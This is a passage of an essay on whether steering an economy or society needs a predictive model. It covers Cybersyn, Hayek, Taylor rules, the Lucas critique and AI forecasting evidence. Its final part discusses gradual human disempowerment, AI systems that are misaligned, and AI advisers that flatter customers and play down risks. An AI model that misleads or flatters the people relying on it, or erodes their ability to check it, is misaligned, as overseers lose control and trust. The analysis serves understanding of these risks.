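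The clearest evidence that steering doesn't require a model would be an agent that did well on a wide range of new goals, with long delays and irreversible mistakes, but had no model that anybody could recover or that it used. A failed probe would not prove that a model was absent. For example, a linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT would have missed the board that the network does represent. Where Richens and colleagues' theorem applies, a competent agent must contain a model, so an experiment can only test whether the agent uses it.

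One way to test whether an agent uses a shared model or a separate habit for each goal is to change what it represents about a single action and see how far the effects spread. Suppose an agent can reach any room in a building, and a researcher edits its activations so that it treats one door as locked. If it uses a shared model, its routes to every room beyond that door should change, including routes it has never practised. If it has separate habits, an edit that changes one route should leave most of the others unchanged.

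A fair test of the case for feedback would compare two versions of the same game, which none of these studies did. Researchers could train identical networks on ordinary Sokoban and on a version in which the player can also pull boxes, so that most mistakes can be undone. If the second network solved new levels just as well without developing connections that represent where each push leads, that would support Brooks's view for tasks with reversible errors. If it developed them anyway, feedback would look less like an alternative to a model, even where mistakes can be undone.

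## Does steering a society need a model of it?

Nobody can rerun a government under different conditions, as researchers can with a neural network, so evidence on whether institutions need models comes from history and economists' simulations. The theorems are of limited help because a society violates several of their assumptions.

### Where the theorems stop applying

In Conant and Ashby's proof, the designer can change the regulator's behaviour without changing how often each state of the system occurs. But people learn what the authorities do and adjust to it. Suppose a tax office can inspect either restaurants or builders each year, and a cheat gains £1,000 if no inspector comes but loses £3,000 if one does. If the office follows any fixed rule that people can work out, such as alternating between the trades, the trade that won't be inspected that year will cheat. If the office chooses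 by tossing a coin, a cheat loses £1,000 on average, so neither trade has a reason to cheat. The best regulator here acts at random, and removing the randomness would make it worse.

The tax office is also part of the society it regulates. Wonham's version of the internal model principle assumes that the source of disturbance evolves independently of the controller. But strikes and bank runs are often responses to what a government has done or is about to do, and the officials handling them may sympathise with the strikers or have deposits at the bank affected.

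All the theorems take the goal as given, as when a room's owner sets the thermostat, but the members of a society disagree about its goals. Societies also change. Richens and colleagues assume that the probability of each outcome of an action never changes. Conant and Ashby allowed for slow change, with a new mapping for each period, but a new law or a war can change an economy within weeks.

These failures don't show that a government can manage without a model. They leave the question to be argued case by case.

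### Project Cybersyn

The best-known attempt to run an economy on Ashby's principles took place in Chile between 1971 and 1973. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalised all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and was struggling to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) recounts what followed.

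Beer took from Ashby the idea that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it faces. No ministry has as many responses as an economy has problems, so Beer wanted each factory to deal with most of its own and pass upwards only those it couldn't solve. Beer's design had five levels of management, modelled on the human nervous system. The lower three ran daily operations, and the upper two planned ahead and set the general direction. The project built on this design, Cybersyn, had four parts:

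| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network linking nationalised firms to Santiago | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Software to check production figures and give warnings | First printout in March 1972; more than 100 industries by May 1973 |
| CHECO | Simulator of the whole economy | Never left the experimental stage |
| Opsroom | Control room with seven chairs and wall screens | Prototype in December 1972, never operational |

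For Cyberstride, engineers picked about five important indicators in each plant and set a normal range for each. When a figure left its range, the plant's manager was supposed to get a warning and a fixed time to correct the problem before the next level up was told. The software also used statistical forecasting to judge whether an odd figure was a passing anomaly or the start of a trend. This design is mostly error feedback. Cyberstride could project a fall in a mill's cloth production, but it did not estimate what would happen if the ministry sent the mill more cotton.

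Only CHECO was meant to supply that sort of prediction. Beer wanted it to be "the government's experimental laboratory", in which ministers could try out long-term policies before adopting them. The engineer Ron Anderton led most of the work from England, using a simulation language developed at MIT, while a team in Chile checked the calculations. When they tested the simulator on national statistics, the results were poor. Medina reports that Beer's team blamed delays in the statistics. They may have been right, but a wrong model would also have given poor results. *Aprendiendo del pasado* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the original program and converted it to modern software, so it may now be possible to find out whether the delays or the model were at fault.

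The simulator did have some influence. Chile planned to invest most of its foreign earnings in copper. According to Beer, in *Brain of the Firm*, the simulations, "however 'unreliable'", conveyed that an economy under such pressure would change much faster than the copper investment could pay off. Beer began looking for exports that could earn money sooner, including wine and fish. A predictive model thus guided an adviser's search, though there is no sign that it changed the national plan.

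The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike against the government. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from a later book, describes a command centre with 20 telex machines running at once. From about 2,000 messages a day, officials learned which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were short. An official at CORFO credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers. The government survived, but had to bring three senior military officers into the cabinet.

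A sceptical set of notes, also called *Project Cybersyn*, points out that this coordination seems to have used neither Cyberstride, the control room, nor any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. That seems right, and it makes the strike good evidence for the value of fast information but little evidence for the value of a central model. The officials must have predicted things such as which factory would stop first without fuel, but they did this in their heads.

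After the strike, CORFO used the network to write a daily report on production from figures a few days old. Previously, the government had waited six months for such figures. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so nobody knows whether a finished simulator would have helped. It would have had a hard task because, as Medina writes, the engineers were modelling an economy that "refused to remain constant", with only some of the variables they needed. Production figures left out inflation, hoarding and the loss of foreign credit, which were the country's worst economic problems by then.

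Beer also used the regulator theorem to argue against monetarism, the doctrine that governments should control inflation through the money supply. He argued that a regulator works only as far as its model of the system is adequate, and that a single control can match a varied economy only by making the economy less varied. Ashby's law doesn't support this. The number of responses a regulator needs depends on which outcome it has to hold steady. A central bank that cares only about inflation doesn't need a different response for every state of the economy, just as a thermostat doesn't need one for every arrangement of the furniture. Beer's argument is stronger against anyone who expects one control to manage jobs, growth and inflation together.

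### Prices instead of a plan

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against a central model in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, on the grounds that the facts an economic planner would need are never all in one place. Much of what matters is local and short-lived, such as a half-empty ship that could take more cargo or a machine that stands idle on Fridays. The people on the spot know these things, but averaging removes them from the statistics that reach a ministry.

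Hayek answered that prices coordinate what these people do. If tin becomes scarce, its users have to economise, and it makes no difference to them whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Suppose, for example, that at a price of p, buyers want 100 − 5p tonnes of tin and mines supply 20 + 3p. At a price of 10, both come to 50 tonnes. When there is a shortage, merchants raise the price by 0.1 for each missing tonne. If a mine closes and supply falls by 16 tonnes at every price, the price rises from 10 to 11.6, then 11.92, and eventually settles at 12. If instead a new industry wants 16 tonnes at any price, the price follows the same path. In both cases the original buyers cut their use from 50 tonnes to 40 without needing to know why the price rose.

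The merchants' rule is integral control, the method that removed the constant error in the cold store. The price is a stored number that they keep adjusting while a shortage lasts. They need to know that a higher price reduces the shortage, and roughly how strongly they can react without overshooting, but they don't need a model of mining or of the industries that use tin.

Hayek denied that everyone's local predictions could, or needed to, be brought together in one place. He did not argue that people could do without models. A mine owner deciding whether to dig a new shaft still has to predict the price of tin years ahead, because feedback works poorly when it is delayed, and that prediction can be badly wrong.

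Beer accepted part of this. He wanted workers to design the models of their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than the people who spent their lives in it. Medina found that in practice the engineers often talked down to the workers or dealt only with the managers, and so lost some of the local knowledge that both Beer and Hayek valued. One engineer recalled that Cyberstride's results went straight to CORFO, without the warning that the plant's manager was supposed to get first.

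Prices also regulate only some of what people care about. They ration tin, but if nobody has to pay for the smoke from a smelter, the price of tin doesn't reflect it. And a higher freight rate would probably not have moved many trucks in October 1972, since the strike was meant to halt the economy. Some institution still has to steer outcomes such as clean air or a stable currency.

### A formula for interest rates

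Monetary policy is a better test than Cybersyn, because central banks have steered inflation for decades and economists have compared many ways of doing it. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to one another overnight:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which the country's output exceeds its trend. The 2 in the bracket is the inflation target. The first 2 is the *real* interest rate (the rate minus inflation) that Taylor assumed for an economy on target. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above trend, the rate should be 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after subtracting inflation.

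A clerk with a pocket calculator could apply this rule. It contains no estimate of what a higher interest rate does to prices or jobs, so it has no predictive model. It is proportional error feedback, and like the proportional controller in the cold store, it can leave a lasting error. Suppose the real rate that keeps output on trend falls from 2% to 1%, so that the rule's constant is one point too high. Once the economy has settled, 2 + 0.5(π − 2) must equal 1, so inflation stays at 0% instead of 2%.

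A *first-difference* rule avoids this by adjusting the last interest rate in response to the errors, instead of calculating the level from scratch. When output is on trend, the rate stops changing only if inflation is on target, whatever the right real rate is. This is integral control again, with the interest rate as the stored number.

The formula also includes a political judgment about how much weight to give unemployment relative to inflation. With inflation at 4% and output 4% below trend, it gives a rate of 5%. If the coefficient on the output gap were 1 instead of 0.5, the rate would be 3%. Someone who minds unemployment more than inflation may well prefer 3%, and neither feedback nor a model can show that this preference is wrong.

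### Rules tuned to the wrong model

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested what happens when a central bank's model of the economy is wrong. They used four models of the American economy, including Taylor's and one from the Federal Reserve's staff. For each model and each type of rule, they worked out the lowest combinations of inflation volatility and output volatility that a central bank could achieve without moving interest rates too much. Then they tried rules designed for one model in the others.

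A simple first-difference rule designed for any one of the four models did almost as well in each of the other three as the best rule of its kind for that model. More complicated rules, which reacted to more variables or to older data, could be fitted more closely to one model but typically did badly in the others.

A small invented example shows why. Let x be the gap between inflation and its target, let u be the bank's correction, and suppose a random shock with a variance of 1 arrives at each step. In economy A, inflation has momentum, and in economy B it doesn't:

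A: x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.4x(t−1) − u(t) + shock

B: x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − u(t) + shock

A bank that believes in A can cancel everything except the new shock by setting u(t) = 1.2x(t) − 0.4x(t−1). A simpler bank that also believes in A, but looks only at the latest figure, does best with u(t) = 1.2x(t). The table gives the resulting variance of inflation around its target.

| Rule | If A is true | If B is true |
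|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.49 | 2.78 |
| Latest figure only | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Latest two figures | 1.00 | 2.14 |

The elaborate rule is perfect if the bank's beliefs are right. If they are wrong, it corrects for momentum that isn't there, and most of the benefit of a policy is lost. The simple rule loses 19% of the benefit in either case. A bank should therefore use the elaborate rule if it is sure of A, but not if it has serious doubts.

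Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005) found something similar with a more modern type of model in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*. A rule that only stabilised wage growth did nearly as well as the best possible policy, and kept doing well when they changed the model's parameters. The best policy depended heavily on their assumptions about how firms and workers set wages, a process economists did not understand well.

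These results favour simple feedback, but all four models in the 1999 study assume that people have accurate expectations, that wages or prices are slow to adjust, and that money has no effect on output in the long run. A rule that works in all four could still fail in an economy where one of those assumptions is false. Researchers also had to use models to find out that simple rules were safe.

### When people react to the policy

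In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why a model that has predicted an economy well for years may be useless for choosing a new policy. This argument is called the *Lucas critique*. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has varied around 2%, and everybody expects 2%. An economist plots unemployment against inflation, finds that the data reliably fit the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and advises the government that inflation of 6% would reduce unemployment to 3%. In the first year it does. Then people come to expect 6%, unions and firms write it into their contracts, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

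The economist's line was accurate while the old policy lasted, but it failed afterward because that policy had been holding one of the line's terms constant. In the language of Richens and colleagues, the probability that an action leads to a given next state changed when the regulator changed its policy. Their theorem covers only environments where this cannot happen.

Feedback alone would have done worse. Suppose a government with no model raises inflation by whatever it takes to keep unemployment at 3%, and people expect each year's inflation to equal the last. Inflation must then exceed expectations by four points every year, so it rises to 6%, 10%, 14% and so on. Unemployment would stay exactly on target, so a government that watched only unemployment would not notice the problem.

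Beer ran into a smaller version of this problem. He planned to give citizens dials to show a government how pleased they were during a televised debate. In a trial with about fifteen of the project's own members and ten dials, Beer reports, the audience quickly learned to rig the system, for instance by alternating approval and disapproval to confuse the lecturer. The dials no longer measured how pleased people were, because the people holding them knew what the readings were for.

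The usual remedy is to put people's expectations into the model. In the model behind Taylor's research, households and firms know the central bank's rule and take it into account when they spend, invest and set prices. The bank's model therefore has to include how people model the bank. Taylor admits that this is unrealistic just after a change of policy, when people may not have heard of the new rule or may doubt that it will last. They judge the bank by its past record, and many have already signed contracts based on the old assumptions. So the model is least reliable when a government most needs it, and Taylor advises making policy changes gradually and in public.

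This gives simple rules a second advantage. Conant and Ashby's theorem requires the regulator to match the system, but in monetary policy it also helps if the people in the economy can predict the regulator. Workers who are confident that the central bank will bring inflation back to 2% have less reason to demand 6% more pay, and they can hardly be that confident if the bank's policy is too complicated to follow.

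### The designer's model

The Taylor rule contains no predictive model, but Taylor needed several to arrive at it, just as a thermostat's designer needs a model that the thermostat itself doesn't contain. He based the form of the rule on a comparison of nine economic models and his own simulations of seven large economies. In those simulations, fixing exchange rates nearly doubled the fluctuations in output in Germany and Japan, and in most countries responding to both prices and output worked better than responding to prices alone. The models gave the same direction for interest rate changes but different sizes, so Taylor chose round numbers.

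Even a rule that responds to nothing takes some knowledge to set. An older proposal was to increase the money supply by a fixed percentage every year. Clarida (2022) remarks that a central bank could pick that percentage on its own. To pick it well, the bank has to predict how fast output will grow and how quickly money will change hands. By Taylor's arithmetic, if output grows by 2.5% a year and money changes hands at a steady speed, money growth of 4.5% gives inflation of 2%. In the 1980s that speed proved unsteady over short periods, and the rule cannot correct for that.

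There is some evidence that a central bank could instead find a good rule by trial and error. Nobody at the Federal Reserve was following Taylor's formula between 1987 and 1992, yet it closely matched what the bank did, except in the weeks and months after the 1987 stock-market crash. But the Federal Reserve's committee had its staff's model forecasts at every meeting, so it was hardly regulating without a model. Trial and error is also slow. Taylor thinks a rule has to stay in place for at least several years to have its proper effect. At five years each, comparing eight rules would take forty years, and the economy would have changed by the end.

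Designers also have to decide when to set a rule aside. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel to $46 by mid-October. American government economists estimated that a temporary rise of 50% would raise the general price level by about 1% and later reduce output by about as much. Taken literally, Taylor's formula would first have added 1.5 percentage points to the interest rate. Taylor argued that this would have been a mistake if the rise in oil prices was temporary, and there was good reason to think it was. The price of oil for immediate delivery rose by $25, but the price for delivery in December 1991 rose by only about $4. Market prices supplied the forecast, in line with Hayek's hopes for them, but somebody had to recognize that it mattered and that the formula did not include it.

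Earlier that year, American long-term interest rates had risen by three-quarters of a point. If investors were expecting more inflation, the Federal Reserve had a reason to keep its own rate up. Another possible cause was the coming unification of Germany, which would increase the demand for capital around the world. The Federal Reserve could not wait a year to find out which it was. Economists simulated the effect of unification and found that it could plausibly raise interest rates by about one percentage point, enough to explain the whole rise even if investors did not expect more inflation.

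A central bank that kept the formula but dismissed its economists could continue setting interest rates for years, and in quiet times few people would notice. If the constant in the formula became wrong, inflation would drift from its target and the bank could eventually correct the constant. But in the autumn of 1990, such a bank would have raised interest rates while the economy was slowing.

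## Where AI systems already supply the model

A central bank that dismissed its economists could still get predictions from an AI system. Whether that would change who steers depends on the bank's *operative model*, the model whose predictions in fact settle which action an institution takes. Three questions help to locate it:

1. Who or what produces the prediction of what each action would do?
2. Could anybody in the institution produce such a prediction, or check one, without the system?
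3. When the staff disagree with the prediction, does the institution act on it anyway?

Suppose the bank asks an AI system how much a rise in interest rates would increase unemployment. If the bank's economists make their own estimate and the committee sometimes prefers it, the system is an adviser. If the committee sides with the system whenever the two estimates differ, the system's model is the one guiding policy, even though the bank still employs economists. And if nobody at the bank can make or check an estimate any more, the committee can only guess or accept the system's figure.

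When the staff and the system recommend the same thing, the committee's decision doesn't show which of them it trusts. If they agree on 90 decisions out of 100, only the other ten show whose model the committee is using. The test also leaves out systems that only gather data or sort individual cases, such as by picking tax returns to inspect, because they don't predict what a policy would do.

### Predicting events

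AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting events. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. People still took the first four places when Wilson ranked all participants individually. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

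The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own benchmark in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute had last collected their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It has not found that language models match superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits its sample is small.

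Another criticism concerns who produces the prediction. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the benchmark gives each entrant the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants would have done better by copying that price. No entrant, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it after a correction for having tested 527 entrants. If a bot's forecast stays close to the price, much of the prediction comes from the traders.

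### Predicting what an action would do

These contests mostly test forecasts of what will happen, but a regulator choosing between actions needs a model that predicts the effects of each one. A forecaster can predict events very well by correctly guessing what governments will do, without knowing what would happen if they did something else.

A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event occurs, but it can mislead anyone who uses it to choose. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of voters who turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad. A forecast that the economy will do badly if the opposition wins could then be right even if the opposition's policies would do no harm.

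Interest rates show the same problem in numbers. Suppose a central bank usually cuts them when it sees signs of a recession, and the figures for 100 quarters are as follows:

| Warning signs | Bank's action | Quarters | Followed by recession | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | cut | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| yes | no cut | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| no | cut | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| no | no cut | 60 | 9 | 15% |

A recession followed 11 of the 35 cuts, or 31%, but only 12 of the 65 quarters without a cut, or 18%. An accurate conditional forecaster would therefore expect more recessions after cuts. But if only the warning signs influence both the bank and the economy, a cut lowers the risk of recession by a third, from 60% to 40% or from 15% to 10%. A bank that confused the two kinds of forecast would stop cutting rates when cuts helped most.

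The remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances, as in the rows of the table. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, and that nobody has studied how well it works. The remedy fails if the list omits something that influences both the decision and the outcome, such as a rumour known only to the bank.

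About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

Companies already sell forecasts of what would follow from a customer's own choices. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate tool if the condition is something they control, such as how much to fund a project. That tool forecasts the outcome under each alternative, so it is meant to supply the kind of prediction an operative model requires.

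### Worlds that can be replayed

Nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened if a government had acted differently. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, give a language model a written report of its state, and ask for forecasts. They then run the simulation forward 1,000 times with different random numbers to estimate the true probabilities. They tested 24 models, mostly at the lowest reasoning settings available, so the same models might do better at higher settings.

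One of the worlds is Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. After each model made a forecast, the researchers revealed one true fact about the game's future and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount so often that, on average, the second forecasts were no better than the first.

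One test used a simulated epidemic to measure directly how well models predict the effects of an action. The models had to forecast new infections in a population of 5,000 if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine that cut the risk of infection from each exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%.

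Simple arithmetic suggests why. If each infected person would infect three others in an unprotected population, and a share v of people get the vaccine, the number becomes

R = 3 × (1 − 0.95v)

This gives an R of 2.29 at 25% coverage, 1.58 at 50% and 0.44 at 90%, before counting people already immune. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. At 90% coverage, a forecaster who realises that the epidemic will die out is close to the right answer. At 25%, the epidemic continues, and the forecaster has to work out how much the vaccine slows it.

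The arithmetic also matters for the test's second question. A health ministry with one competent epidemiologist could use it to check an AI system's forecast in a minute. When Lee and colleagues tested the 24 models on the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 beat a forecast from the standard textbook equations. In this field, people can still make good predictions without an AI system, provided the ministry keeps someone who knows the equations.

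If a prediction gets the direction of a change right but its size wrong, the error matters less to a central bank, which can raise interest rates a little and then adjust, than to a ministry that has to order vaccine doses months ahead.

### Trials and simulated people

Results from real trials are more favourable to AI. Economists often publish the plan of a trial before running it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to language models without web access and asked them to predict results that became public only after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the model's median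 error would be about 0.8 points.

Most of the effects were small, so a forecaster who always predicted no effect would seldom have been far off. Squared errors allow a fairer comparison. On the questions for which Vivalt could subtract the trials' random noise, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 62% lower than that of always predicting no effect. The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. For five of the six, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

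Vivalt compared the models with statistical benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show whether they beat experienced economists. The trials had unusually detailed plans, and Vivalt suspects that such trials may be the easiest to forecast. A trial that gives a thousand people a cash grant also hardly changes prices and wages in the rest of the country, whereas a national policy that gives everybody one may change them a good deal and may lead people to expect the next grant. A model that forecasts trials accurately is therefore still open to the Lucas critique.

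Other researchers ask a language model to answer as each of many imagined people would, then compare the answers with and without a policy. They often validate the simulated population by checking that its answers resemble real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this check is inadequate. Suppose a reminder letter raises vaccination from 36% to 40%, and a simulation gives 34% without the letter and 42% with it. Each figure is off by two points, but the estimated effect is eight points when the true effect is four.

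Li and Ji used three models to imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as those of simple regressions. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Showing the models examples from similar respondents made the individual answers more realistic but the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

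One reason may be that the simulated people were too consistent. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11. In one model's answers the correlation was 0.39, and prompting the model to reason from values to behaviour raised it to 0.75. A ministry that relied on simulated people like these would overestimate how much changing people's beliefs changes their behaviour.

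The three models were small and are now old. Vivalt's results suggest that newer ones do better when asked to predict an effect directly, but errors in effect size persist. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments, but not always their size. They recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, which keeps the AI system as an adviser. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) adds that most of the evidence for such simulations comes from online experiments that measure attitudes. Its own comparison uses official vaccination records from two field trials in Ghana and Sweden, which are closer to what a ministry needs to predict.

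Predictions are also weaker where a government would value them most. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), a test built on 40 cases from published policy research, reports that language models fail when the true finding is counterintuitive. Officials would probably have guessed the intuitive findings without help. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested forecasts of how a simulated system responds to an intervention. Every model did well when the intervention repeated one from the system's history and much worse when it went beyond the range of past interventions. Language models still had their clearest advantage over simple statistical methods on the new interventions, so a government facing something unprecedented might reasonably consult one while doubting its answer.

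### Advice or reliance

AI systems thus produce many predictions about actions, and some are good. Evidence that an institution depends on these predictions is much harder to find. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a clear example of AI forecasts serving only as advice. It publishes forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, and readers can compare them and ignore any of them.

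A model described as a policy model isn't necessarily used to steer policy either. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) presents a language model that predicts which of China's flexible workers will enrol in a pension scheme. The model is intended for policy analysis, and expert judges preferred its explanations to those of its competitors. But the paper leaves systematic comparisons of alternative policies to future work.

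None of these works traces an AI system's prediction to a decision by a central bank, finance ministry or government department, so they provide no evidence about whether any such body relies on AI predictions. Officials may well consult language models every day, but that alone would show only that they receive advice. To establish reliance, a researcher would need the system's forecast, the staff's own forecast from before they saw it, and the final decision, for enough cases in which the two forecasts pointed to different actions.

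Small organisations may be the first to rely on an AI system's model. A charity with no analysts could ask FutureSearch's tool which of two projects to fund and then fund the one with the better forecast. If it did so every time, the model guiding those grants would be in the AI system. The charity could hire people to check the forecasts, but Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem.

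### Whether people keep the skill

The answer to the test's second question can change over time even if nobody is dismissed, because economists who stop making their own forecasts may lose the ability to notice a bad one.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients. After it was introduced, the rate in colonoscopies done without it was 22%. The study compared different patients at different times, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed.

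Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different task from predicting what a policy will do. A doctor may perform hundreds of colonoscopies a year, while a central bank's committee makes only a handful of interest-rate decisions and waits many months to see the results. Economists might lose their skill faster because they have fewer chances to practise, or they might keep it because it depends more on theory than on habit. The colonoscopy figures don't show which would happen.

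A ministry could test whether its analysts' own forecasting has worsened by having them make some forecasts without the system each year and comparing their errors with those from before the ministry adopted it. The Metaculus professionals' tie with the bots shows that human forecasting skill still exists in 2026. But those professionals are a selected group who practise constantly, so their results don't show how well a ministry's own staff would forecast if the system were switched off.

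## What follows if only AI systems hold the model

A ministry whose staff can no longer make or check a forecast without an AI system still has all its legal powers, but it can use them well only if the system's forecasts are good. The worry about this situation can take the form of an argument in four steps:

1. Steering a society towards varied, long-term goals requires a predictive model of it.
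2. AI systems may become the only holders of such a model.
3. People could then steer towards those goals only through the AI systems.
4. Human influence would therefore depend on what the systems aim at and on how well people can check them.

The conclusion does not establish whether this dependence would be bad. For example, most patients who depend completely on a surgeon while under anaesthetic are glad afterwards that they did.

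### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, is the fullest statement of a worry like this. They argue that people could lose influence over their own civilisation without any AI system seizing power, because machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and workers. If machines fill those roles, people have less to bargain with. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics would also make one another worse.

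In one passage that comes close to the second and third steps, politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. The wider argument doesn't depend on predictive models, though, and would still apply if officials understood their society perfectly but nobody needed their work.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the task as reaching a stable state in which AI is more capable than people in essentially all domains but people still have effective control of the future. The alternative it considers is to plan for a future that people don't control and try to make it good, which it describes as extremely hard.

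*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only if the AI systems are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want from them, or if a few people end up with all the power. Even if machines do all the work, their owners receive the income, and governments can tax whatever the machines earn for themselves. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a remedy. By the notes' rough estimate, everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

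Most people would have no more influence under a few dozen executives than under machines. An AI system can also do exactly what a company or ministry asks while that institution serves the public badly. A leader who slows down to keep people in charge may lose out to a rival who doesn't.

The same notes also contain an attempt at the strongest version of the worry, which turned out to be more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks. Truthful advisers are still available, but only a shrinking minority of customers uses them.

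In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people would notice, argue and organise.

Such resistance is a kind of error feedback, so it works only if people notice the loss in time and respond in a way that helps. They also need leverage. Chile's truck owners could threaten the government in 1972 because the economy needed their trucks and drivers. Drivers already replaced by machines could not make the same threat, and this is the kind of loss Kulveit and colleagues mean.

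### What the theorems support

The best support for the first step is a proof by Richens and colleagues that if an agent is competent at many long sequences of goals, its choices contain a predictive model. Democratic government looks somewhat like that case, since voters may want cheaper housing in one decade and shorter hospital queues in the next. Narrow correction, however, can be done without such a model. Agents with only immediate goals don't need transition probabilities, and a clerk can apply a formula for interest rates without predicting anything.

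Even for many goals, the theorem only indirectly supports the claim that steering a system requires a model of it. The proof assumes a success rate that no government can guarantee, and a country that gets by on correcting its worst mistakes as they appear may never meet the theorem's conditions.

The theorems don't support the second step. If a minister, some officials and an AI system choose policies together, the regulator is the whole group. A proof that the group's choices contain a model doesn't show which member holds it. That is an empirical question, and the evidence on current uses doesn't settle it.

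In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi give a reason to doubt that any single system will ever hold the whole model. They treat language models as *coarse-grainings*, simplified summaries that leave out most of the detail, like prices or census categories. Training a statistical model to do well on average makes it worse in rare situations, and its output may not show that a situation is rare. An official can rethink a policy after meeting an odd case, whereas an algorithm may apply its old categories with unjustified confidence. Later systems may cope better with odd cases, but any summary small enough to be useful has to omit something.

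They also describe how AI could bring scattered knowledge together. The files in a field office in Nebraska might matter only when combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. A language model could connect all three, though no official would have read them all. So the second step could become partly true through ordinary improvements in record-keeping, while local staff still know things that the system doesn't.

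The third step depends on what people can do without a model of their own. They might judge the results, set the goals, or keep enough of the model to check the system's plans.

### Judging results

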